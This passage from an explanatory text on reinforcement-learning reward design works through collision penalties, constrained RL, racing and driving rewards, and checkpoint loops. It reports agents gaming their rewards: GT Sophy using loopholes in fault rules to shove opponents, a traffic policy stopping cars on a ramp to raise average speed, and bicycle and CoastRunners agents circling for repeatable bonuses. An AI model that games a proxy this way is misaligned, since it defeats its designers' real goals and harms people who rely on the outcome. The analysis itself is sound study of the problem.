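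Suppose the robot must go around a shelf that sticks out into its path. Each extra cell of clearance adds two steps, one out and one back, which lowers the total reward by 0.2. The collision penalty is zero whether the robot passes one cell away or five, so the best path is the closest one that avoids contact. Raising the collision penalty from 1 to 100 doesn't change this, because none of these paths includes a collision.

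More generally, an agent that picks a clearance δ is minimising

$$c_{\text{step}}\,N(\delta) + C\,P(\text{contact} \mid \delta)$$

where N(δ) is the number of steps on the path and C is the collision penalty. N usually grows with δ. If the agent moves precisely and knows where the obstacle is, the probability of contact is zero at any positive clearance, so the minimum lies right next to the surface.

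If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, passing right beside the shelf might carry a 5% risk of a bump that moving one cell further away would remove. With a collision penalty of 1, moving away reduces the expected collision penalty by 0.05 but adds 0.2 in step penalties. The extra cell becomes worthwhile only when the collision penalty exceeds 4. A larger penalty can therefore make the agent keep some distance from the shelf, but only to avoid risks it meets in training.

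This makes a tight path fragile when conditions change. Fuchs and colleagues tested their trained car on a track with less grip than the one it learned on, and it hit the outer edge in the three sharpest curves. When they delayed its controls by a tenth of a second, it braked too late for the sharpest curve, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds.

### An arm that learned to keep its distance

Hao tested the zero-clearance argument on the simulated arm that reaches around two pillars. The policy receives the position and speed of the arm's tip and the location of the goal, but no information about the pillars. It can learn roughly where they are because they return to the same places at the start of every episode, although each then drifts by up to 15 millimetres. The pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres in training, and Hao tested the finished policies on pillars with radii of up to 55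 millimetres.

One version of the reward left out the penalty for being close to a pillar. In the full version, this *proximity penalty* applies within 80 millimetres of the surface and equals

$$1.5\left(\frac{80 - \delta}{80}\right)^2 \text{ per step, with } \delta \text{ in millimetres}$$

The arms learned an average minimum clearance of 9.6 millimetres without the penalty and 47.9 millimetres with it. The penalty is 1.16 per step at the smaller clearance and 0.24 at the larger one. Keeping the larger clearance therefore reduces the penalty by 0.92 for each step near a pillar, which far outweighs the step penalty of 0.05 for a slightly longer route.

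Hao trained 30 policies with each of these two rewards, and ten with each of two larger collision penalties but no proximity penalty. Success again means reaching the goal without a collision:

| Reward | Minimum clearance | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm | Runs with at least 50% success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
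| Contact penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Contact penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Contact penalty 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

At the training radius, the difference between the two main versions wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44), so a designer who tested only on the training pillars would have had little reason to prefer either arm. When the pillars grew, both arms kept to the same paths because they couldn't detect the change. A margin of 47.9 millimetres was usually enough to absorb a 25-millimetre increase, but a margin of 9.6 millimetres was soon used up.

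Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 had almost no effect on clearance. At 50 times the original penalty, average clearance nearly doubled and collisions at the training radius fell from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes, but only two of the ten policies handled the largest pillars well. This fits the calculation for the robot and the shelf. The pillars' drift created some risk of contact in training, so a large enough penalty favored keeping slightly more distance, but not leaving enough room for pillars nearly twice as wide. Hao fully tested only these two values, so a still larger penalty might work better, though it could also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

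Poor information about the pillars doesn't seem to explain the failure. In another 20 runs, Hao gave the policies the pillars' positions and sizes, but policies trained without the proximity penalty still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest radius. Adding the penalty also raised the safe success rate at that radius with two other learning algorithms, from 2.9% to 85.1% with one and from 5.1% to 85.5% with the other.

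The extra clearance lengthened the average path by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 metres. The arms with the proximity penalty also failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of episodes at the training radius, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area. Halving the penalty's weight reduced the clearance to 25 millimetres and led to collisions in about 43% of episodes with the largest pillars. Doubling it increased the clearance to 68 millimetres, but three of ten policies never learned to reach the goal.

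These results come from one simulated task with a fixed layout. The arm could pass through the pillars, the collision check covered only its tip, and the margin didn't adapt to the obstacle's size. Hao suggests that the light penalty for contact partly explains the steep fall in success, because the arm went through larger pillars instead of taking a detour. That explanation can't be quite right for the arms that couldn't sense the pillars, since they followed the same path at every radius. The light penalty could only have affected the path they learned in training.

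A proximity penalty also has little effect if it is too small relative to the other rewards. In the pavement model from He and colleagues, the penalty per step is 0.001 divided by the distance in metres to the centre of the nearest obstacle, capped at 0.02. At γ = 0.99, arriving one step later takes about 7 points off a 2000-point goal bonus 100 steps away, and the extra step earns back at most 2 points of closeness reward. Even 100 steps at the maximum proximity penalty would total only 2 points, so avoiding it hardly justifies one extra step around an obstacle. Any safe distance the model keeps must come mainly from its imitation training or the risk of the 200-point collision penalty.

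### When the penalty stops the agent from moving

Suppose now that the robot can stand still and collisions don't end the episode. Standing still for all 200 steps returns −20. An untrained robot that bumps into something on 30% of its steps and never finds the goal returns −20 − 60 = −80. If a successful attempt still returns +7, moving beats standing still only when the robot succeeds more than 69% of the time. With a collision penalty of 10 instead of 1, the failed attempt returns −620, and the required success rate rises to about 96%.

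Driving to the goal without a bump returns +7 in both cases, so the optimal policy hasn't changed. As with crashing early, the robot may settle for the alternative before it has learned to drive well, and a larger collision penalty makes that more likely.

Standing still can also be optimal if even a perfect driver can't avoid collisions. Suppose people bump into the robot an average of 1.5 times per trip, but never when it stays where it is. At a penalty of 20 per bump, a trip returns 7 − 30 = −23, which is worse than the −20 for standing still. More training won't help in that case, so the designer would have to lower the penalty, raise the goal reward or accept that the robot shouldn't make the trip.

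Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) produced this kind of paralysis deliberately in *Trajectory First*. In their task, a simulated robot arm has to press a button on a box without touching the rest of the box. They compared ways to train five policies that press the button differently, for example with different parts of the arm. Under the normal reward, the arm gets up to 0.001 per step for being close to the button and loses up to 0.2 per step for touching the box. One step of hard contact can therefore cancel the closeness reward for a whole 200-step episode. The reward for pushing the button down is larger, but the arm has to touch the button to receive it.

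Braun and colleagues then increased the collision penalties "significantly", without stating by how much. With a standard method for training varied policies, the arm never touched the object and returns were close to zero. Their own method first searched for complete arm movements that pressed the button, then used them as training examples. Under the same larger penalties, all its policies pressed the button, although their returns fell too.

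The arms that avoided the button had missed a better policy. Showing them movements that worked helped them find it, and reducing the penalty might have helped too. The comparison used five runs per method on one simulated task, and without knowing how much the penalty was increased, we can't tell how close an ordinary reward might be to causing the same failure. There was some sign of the problem even at the normal penalty, because when Braun and colleagues added random noise to the policy's parameters to encourage exploration, the arm often hit the box and tended to end up avoiding it.

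*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewards movement, which is another way to prevent freezing. This might not have helped here, because an arm can collect a movement reward by waving in empty space.

### Limiting collisions instead of pricing them

A fixed penalty forces the designer to decide how many steps a collision is worth. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer set a limit on the expected number of collisions instead, and an algorithm adjusts the price. It looks for a policy that maximises

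$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return without collision penalties}] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{collisions}] - d)$$

where d is the limit per episode and λ is an adjustable *multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured collisions} - d)\bigr)$$

Here η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier acts as a collision penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the collision limit and falls when the agent is within it.

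For the robot that saves 15 steps by clipping a corner, the multiplier λ has to exceed 1.5 before the collision-free route becomes better. If the limit is one collision in ten episodes, λ rises past 1.5, the robot stops clipping the corner, and λ starts to fall again. The best solution under this limit is to clip the corner in exactly one episode out of ten, because each allowed collision saves time. The limit also applies to an average, so a robot could meet it even if nearly all its collisions happened in the same dangerous doorway.

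Braun and colleagues use a multiplier for a different purpose, to make sure that each policy earns at least a set share of the best return found so far while another reward encourages the policies to differ. In the search for button-pressing movements, this gave higher returns than a fixed weight tuned by hand. They also argue that a target such as "75% of the best return" is easier for a designer to understand than a weight.

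A multiplier doesn't solve the exploration problem, though. The standard method that failed under inflated collision penalties also used a multiplier. If no policy has pressed the button, the best return so far is about zero, and an arm that never moves can easily earn half of that.

A limit on collisions also doesn't teach a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. Passing an obstacle at one millimetre and passing it at ten centimetres both count as zero collisions, so both meet the limit and training still favours the faster path. As Hao notes, clearance affects the constraint only if the designer includes it in the quantity being limited. A designer could, for instance, limit the number of steps that the arm spends within 80 millimetres of a pillar and let the multiplier set the penalty for those steps. Hao leaves that combination to future work and didn't test any constrained method.

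Another option is to vary the size of the obstacles during training, so that a path with too little clearance sometimes ends in a collision. The probability of contact in the formula for choosing a clearance would then depend on δ well beyond the surface of an average pillar, and even an ordinary collision penalty or limit would favour a wider path. Hao didn't do this because the experiment was meant to test pillar sizes that the arm had never encountered.

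## How should a collision be weighed against progress in traffic?

In traffic, another driver can cause a collision by braking earlier than the agent expects or drifting into its lane. Keeping well away from other cars reduces that risk, but an agent that accepted no risk would never overtake or merge. The designer has to decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, and whether to penalize the agent for collisions it didn't cause.

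### A racing agent that pulled over

Sony AI had to weigh collisions against progress when it trained GT Sophy to race against people in Gran Turismo. After two cars touch, human referees called stewards decide whether a driver deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous and depend on context, and the game records only that contact happened, so the designers had no ready-made measure of fault.

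The agent also needed a reason to risk passing. With only a progress reward, it learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without that danger. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added a bonus for every metre gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for every metre lost.

MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022) report in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* that their agent at first lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. It was sometimes too cautious against skilled human players, braking when other cars came near or giving way to them. To show the effect more clearly, they trained another agent with very large collision penalties. This second agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

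Suppose, for example, that overtaking is worth 1 point and carries a 10% risk of contact, 2% from the agent's own mistakes and 8% from the other driver's. If the agent loses 20 points for every contact, the expected penalty is 2 points and it should stay behind. If it loses 20 points only for contacts it causes, the expected penalty is 0.4 points and it should overtake.

The GT Sophy team tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version had a loophole that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, GT Sophy was shoving cars out of its way and blocking aggressively. Expert players at the game's developer warned that stewards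 would disqualify it.

The team's solution was to add three penalties together:

$$c_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{any contact}] + c_2\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{agent}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{other}}\rVert^2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rear-ending}] + c_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{unsporting contact}]$$

The first collision penalty is small and applies regardless of fault. The second applies when the agent runs into a car in front. It grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so the penalty for a hit at 10 m/s is 25 times the penalty at 2 m/s. The wall penalty instead used the square of the agent's own speed. The third covers rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and contact in a curve unless an opponent hit the agent from behind. The team used it only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a very fast track where raising the first penalty had made the agent timid.

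In the invented example, suppose the agent loses 3 points for any contact and another 20 if it is at fault under the rules. Ordinary overtaking now has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.7 points, so it's still worthwhile. A deliberate shove that doesn't count as a fault would lose 3 points to gain 1, but it would still be worthwhile if it gained 5. The small penalty therefore removes the incentive to exploit a loophole only when the gain is less than the penalty.

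At the July event, GT Sophy's cars received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. GT Sophy lost that team contest 70–86 but won the October rematch 104–52. These are too few incidents to show which side drove more cleanly, but a separate test supports the penalties. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting.

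### Why the training opponents matter as much as the penalty

A penalty for any contact had made the early agent timid, but the final agent raced hard despite having one too. The final agent's penalty was small, but MacAlpine and colleagues mostly credit two other changes. The agent had become better at driving close to other cars, partly because it received more useful information about their positions and speeds. A lower risk of contact means a lower expected penalty, even if the penalty itself stays the same. The team had also chosen better training opponents.

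In a test of how opponents affect learning, five agents trained from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and then raced against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and got middling scores, because those drivers behaved too much alike to prepare them for other opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to contact, so they kept away and raced poorly. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents produced the best results on both collisions and scores.

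Training GT Sophy against copies of itself wasn't enough either. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that has never experienced this will run into the back of them. The designer therefore has to consider the training opponents when setting the collision penalty, because the same penalty can make an agent too aggressive or too timid depending on which opponents it trains against.

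Even with the final weights, the right balance between avoiding collisions and making progress could change during a race. At Sarthe, eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends, and some bumping was almost inevitable with human drivers in the group. For the October race, Wurman and colleagues used one policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. A committee had picked the policies after comparing lap times, collision counts and the opinions of test drivers.

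### At what crash rate does driving still pay?

Some contact is normal in racing, but a road car should meet a much stricter standard. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, often writing to the researchers. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

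| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping rewards. Of the eight they studied in detail, none separated these from the task reward or gave a guarantee that they were harmless |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
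| Can the agent learn to exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one racing reward kept cars in the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | A general warning, for example about passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | A general warning, for example about collision damage and repair costs |
| Did designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
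| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. But the reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, by their account, subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, they calculated a return of 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. By crashing, the car mainly loses the reward for the other 500 metres.

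If a collision ends the episode, the robot from the earlier examples also fails this check, because it gets a return of −2.5 for crashing halfway to its goal and −20 for standing still.

Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when

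$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

One of the two rewards was for a car crossing an intersection. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds. Without discounting, the three returns are:

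- **Success:** 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- **Parked:** −100 × 0.01 = −1
- **Crash halfway:** −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

The ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings for every crash, which is a success rate of 83.5%. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so counting the half-crossing before the crash, the car would drive (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes less often than that scores better than one that stays still.

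The step penalty accounts for part of this tolerance. Without it, the threshold would rise to 210 metres per collision. The original study also had a version with blocked views and a 60-second limit. With everything else unchanged, staying parked for 60 seconds would return −3, and the threshold would fall to 47 metres. A longer time limit would therefore make the reward more tolerant of crashes.

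For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds drive between police-reported collisions. They took an existing estimate for drivers of that age and assumed that being drunk makes a crash 37 times as likely, which gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, with a threshold of about one kilometre per collision, would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. Raising the intersection reward's threshold to the teenagers' level would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

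The comparison with people is rough because crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving an average stretch of road, police records omit many minor collisions, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. However, these differences are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

More importantly, the threshold doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Fewer crashes still give a higher return, so the optimal policy is to cross safely when doing so causes no delay. The low penalty matters when safety takes time. At the intersection, waiting two more seconds for a better view reduces the return by 0.1 points. A collision reduces it by about 11, including the lost reward for getting across, so waiting improves the expected return only if it lowers the risk of a collision by more than about 0.9 percentage points. A car that takes a 0.5% risk to save two seconds is therefore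 following the optimal policy.

### Can the penalty be realistic without stopping the car?

A large collision penalty can teach an unskilled agent to stand still, so designers have a reason to keep it low. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that designers should solve the problem without changing how much risk the task reward allows. The car could start from a reasonably good policy, perhaps one learned by imitation. Or the designer could start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The lower penalty is then temporary shaping and doesn't affect the optimal policy under the final reward. Knox and colleagues didn't test either approach.

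The designer still needs to find the true value. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20 to the passenger, one death would offset 580,000 trips. The calculation would also have to include prices for injuries, delays and damage.

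Progress is also hard to value. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway receives the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi, since being left halfway can be worse than not leaving home.

### A car that improved traffic by refusing to merge

A poor measure of progress can make a car stand still even without a collision penalty. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controlled some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The aim was to keep average commute times short, but the training reward used average speed.

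Policies with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slightly slowed its traffic. Policies with larger networks achieved a higher average speed by stopping their own cars on the ramp, because the cars already on the highway, which far outnumbered the stopped ones, no longer had to slow down. The stopped cars made no progress, and average commute time rose sharply.

Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. If 20 cars are travelling at 28 m/s and one stops while the other 19 speed up to 30 m/s, the average speed rises to 28.5 m/s. Over one kilometre, each of the 19 cars saves about 2.4 seconds, or 45 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has been delayed by more than 45 seconds, the average commute is longer than before.

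These cars, unlike the wolves that ran into a rock, behaved worse as they became more capable, because only the larger networks found the flaw in the reward. The change was abrupt, so a designer who tested the reward with a small network would have seen normal merging and had little warning. In the traffic simulations, giving the policy finer control over acceleration also made the true outcome worse, while the training reward stayed about the same.

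In the traffic simulation, penalizing lane changes too lightly or measuring speed only near the merge made the true outcome worse, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not. Overall, Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five made the true outcome worse, and in four of those the change was sudden.

They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging task, their detectors gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one only 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring commute time directly would have exposed the problem much more reliably.

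### Training one driver with many different penalties

A designer can train a policy with a range of collision penalties instead of choosing one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this in 2025 with Gigaflow, which learns to drive by *self-play*, where copies of the same policy control the other road users. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a later self-play system, attributes most of Gigaflow's variety to settings given to a single shared network.

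Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their reward follows Gigaflow's design:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with C between 0 and 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | the same formula, with a separate C |
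| Crossing the stop line at a red light | between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering too hard | between 0 and −0.01 per step |
| Position in the lane, direction and movement | small amounts at each step |

The simulator draws most of these weights at random for each car and gives them to the policy as inputs. A single policy therefore learns to drive cautiously when the collision weight is high and recklessly when it is low. This gives the simulation a mix of driving styles; the GT Sophy team got similar variety by selecting opponents. After training, the designer can set the weights for the behavior they want.

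Waypoints are about five seconds apart. At 10 m/s, a collision with C = 1 subtracts 2 points, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of progress. With C = 0.1, the penalty is smaller than the reward for one waypoint. If C is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the car's run, so the car loses all later rewards.

Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow, tested among copies of itself, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road. The reward doesn't seem nearly strict enough to explain that record on its own. For a car with Sisask and colleagues' highest collision weight, driving at 10 m/s on a route with eight waypoints, a successful trip returns 2, staying parked returns 0 and crashing halfway returns −1, leaving out the small terms. By Knox and colleagues' method, driving has a higher expected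 return than parking as long as the car travels more than 400 metres per collision. Gigaflow's own weights may differ, but the contrast suggests that a skilled policy can crash very rarely under a lenient reward, at least when the other cars are predictable and driving safely takes little extra time.

The Tartu policies did less well in CARLA, where they were tested with the penalty weights at their maximum. On one set of routes, the policy that was better at completing routes got a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Its rates of collision with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's, so most of the gap came from other failures. The Tartu policies also used networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and hadn't trained on CARLA's maps, so the reward isn't the only possible cause.

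Some of the failures appear to come from the reward. The red-light penalty applied only to the stop line in the car's own lane, and the car sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the simulator used for training.

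The researchers deliberately left out a penalty for running stop signs because they wanted the car to stop only when it needed to give way. They watched 117 stop-sign violations. The car had no need to give way in 62% of them, gave way but stopped in the wrong place in 24%, and failed to stop and created a dangerous situation in 14%. The car learned a good deal about giving way from the collision penalty, but it couldn't learn from that penalty to stop at an empty intersection, as the rule requires.

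The car could also get stuck while avoiding a collision. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle as another came towards it. It and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. In self-play, both drivers would have learned from the same reward, but a driver outside the training group may respond differently. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as a general problem with self-play, since a policy that earns high rewards among its own copies may not coordinate safely with people. To address this, the paper adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human driving.

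A collision count can include crashes the agent did not cause. Of the 15 vehicle collisions involving the Tartu policy in CARLA, three happened when another car hit it from behind, one when another car drove into oncoming traffic, and one had already begun when the test started. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained by self-play on 10 maps collided in 46.6% of tests with simulated traffic and was at fault in 42.8%. With 10,000 maps, it collided in 9.0% and was at fault in 3.2%. The share of collisions that were its fault fell from about nine in ten to just over a third, although it rose back to half with 50,000 maps. A penalty for every collision can therefore become a poorer measure of an agent's mistakes as its driving improves.

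## Why do progress and checkpoint rewards make agents go in circles?

A bonus for progress or for passing a checkpoint can make an agent go in circles if the agent can collect it repeatedly without getting nearer to finishing. If moving towards the goal earns a reward and moving away has no penalty, the agent can step forward, step back and collect the reward again. If a checkpoint gives a reward on every pass, the agent can keep circling through it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. It exists wherever the agent can return to its starting point with more reward than it had when it left.

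### How much is a loop worth?

Suppose the robot's +2 checkpoint lies ten steps from the start and twenty from the goal, and pays on every pass. If the robot needs ten steps to circle back to it, each lap earns 2 − 1 = +1 after step penalties. A robot that circles until the 200-step limit passes the checkpoint 20 times:

$$20 \times 2 - 200 \times 0.1 = +20$$

The intended route returns +9. Reaching the goal at step 30 ends the episode and prevents another 170 steps of circling, so a robot that has discovered the loop will tend to learn to avoid the goal.

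An even better plan is to circle until step 180 and reach the goal on the last step, which returns 36 + 10 − 20 = +26. A bigger goal reward wouldn't prevent this. Even if the goal were worth 1,000, a robot that knew how much time was left would circle 17 extra times first, because each lap adds a point and the robot can still reach the goal afterwards.

Discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry, because every lap delays the goal reward and so shrinks it. Let a lap take L steps and pay b on its last step, with a penalty of c per step. The first bonus is worth γ^(L−1)b, the second γ^(2L−1)b, and so on. Adding up this series gives the value of circling forever:

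$$G_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\gamma^{L-1}\,b}{1-\gamma^L} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Going straight to a goal that is n steps away and worth R gives

$$G_{\text{finish}} = \gamma^{n-1}R - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Circling once and then finishing changes the return by

$$(1-\gamma^L)\,(G_{\text{loop}} - G_{\text{finish}})$$

An extra lap is therefore worthwhile exactly when circling forever is better than finishing. With no time limit, if one extra lap is worthwhile, so is the next, and the robot never finishes.

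For a robot that has just passed the checkpoint and is 20 steps from the goal, the numbers are:

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Finishing | Goal reward needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +1.1 | +2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | +9.1 | +6.4 | 13.2 |
| 0.999 | +99.1 | +7.8 | 103 |

At γ = 0.95, the goal reward of 10 is large enough to make heading for the goal better than circling, because the goal is only 20 steps beyond the checkpoint. If it were 27 steps beyond, circling would again give the higher return. Moving the robot to a larger building can therefore lead to circling, just as it can create an incentive to crash early.

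Raising the step penalty also removes the incentive to circle, but it makes crashing early more attractive. At 0.2 per step, a ten-step lap earns nothing, but a robot that wanders until the time limit loses 40 instead of 20. Ignoring the checkpoint reward, trying is now better than crashing immediately only if the robot succeeds more than 89% of the time, up from 70%.

### A bicycle that rode around its starting point

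A forward-only progress bonus creates a much shorter loop than the checkpoint does. If the robot earns 1 point for each cell it moves toward the goal and loses nothing for retreating, rocking back and forth by one cell earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points every two steps, or 80 points in an episode. Driving straight to the goal would earn only 37 points: 30 for progress plus 10 for the goal, minus 3 for the steps.

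The robot may not even have to move to earn reward. If its distance sensor flickers between 5.0 and 5.1 metres while it stands still, a forward-only bonus credits it with a tenth of a metre of progress every time the reading drops.

The best-known case of this fault comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function encouraged this.

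Suppose the bonus is proportional to the distance gained towards the goal. When the goal is far away, each lap of radius r takes the bicycle about 2r closer to it and then 2r further away again. The agent is rewarded for 2r after riding 2πr, so it earns about a third as much per metre as it would by riding straight, whatever the radius. But riding straight earns reward for only 1,000 metres. After a little over three kilometres of circling, the agent has collected as much progress reward as the whole trip offers, and it can keep earning more.

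This explains why the agent could earn reward by circling, but not why it stayed near the start. Under the assumed reward, it would do better to ride most of the way to the goal first, collecting the bonus three times as fast, and then circle there. The agent may have kept circling near the start because it learned to do that first. Holding a steady turn may also be easier than balancing while steering towards a distant point. If so, the bicycle agent resembles the wolves that ran into the rock, because the reward reinforced a poor habit before the agent had the skill to find something better.

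Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and a move in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. Moving forward therefore gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, enough round trips add up to more than the goal reward, however large it is.

### A boat that scored more by not finishing

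OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people would think the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

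The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

That last comparison shows that the boat's problem was different from the bicycle's. The bicycle agent probably missed a better policy, whereas the boat agent scored higher by circling than it would have by racing, so more training would only have made it circle more efficiently.

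DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, the targets were the game's own scoring system, and the agent had no separate reward for finishing for them to distort. This difference affects the fix. The robot's designer could delete the checkpoint and still have a reward for reaching the goal, but deleting the targets from CoastRunners would leave the agent with nothing to learn from unless the designer first wrote a reward for finishing the race.

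The delay before a target reappears limits how fast the boat can collect points, but a delay alone doesn't stop an agent from gaining by going in circles. If the robot's checkpoint gave its reward again only after 20 steps, a 20-step lap would earn 2 and lose 2 in step penalties, so circling would gain nothing. With three such checkpoints close together, as in the lagoon, the same lap would earn 6 and still lose only 2. To make circling a net loss, the designer would have to make the delay longer than 60 steps, and recalculate it whenever someone added another checkpoint.

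A bonus for an action can also cause this problem. Suppose a soccer-playing robot earns a point each time it touches the ball, because a team needs possession to score. The robot then earns more by tapping the ball repeatedly than by passing it to a teammate.

### A loop in the formula doesn't always produce circling

Some published reward functions might let an agent collect extra reward by repeating the same movements, but the trained agents apparently didn't do this. The underwater vehicle from Mari and colleagues could in principle have rocked back and forth near the exit, because moving backwards wasn't penalized. None of its 100 test episodes ended with it circling until time ran out.

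The discount factor probably explains this. At γ = 0.95, rocking forever is worth only about ten times the reward for a single forward step, so a vehicle near the exit should leave if the exit bonus is larger than that. Mari and colleagues don't give the numbers needed to check this, but a designer would normally make the final bonus much larger than the reward for one step.

Hao's robot arm also had a forward-only progress reward, yet it usually reached its goal. Penalties for time and distance meant that it lost reward while it hovered short of the goal. To judge whether a loop is dangerous, a designer has to add up all the agent's rewards and penalties on the way round, including penalties unrelated to progress.

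### When the shortest line leads into a wall

Progress rewards can fail even when the agent doesn't go in circles, if they measure distance badly. Straight-line distance is easy to calculate, but it ignores walls. An agent rewarded for reducing it can drive into a dead end and stay there, because every way out initially leads away from the goal.

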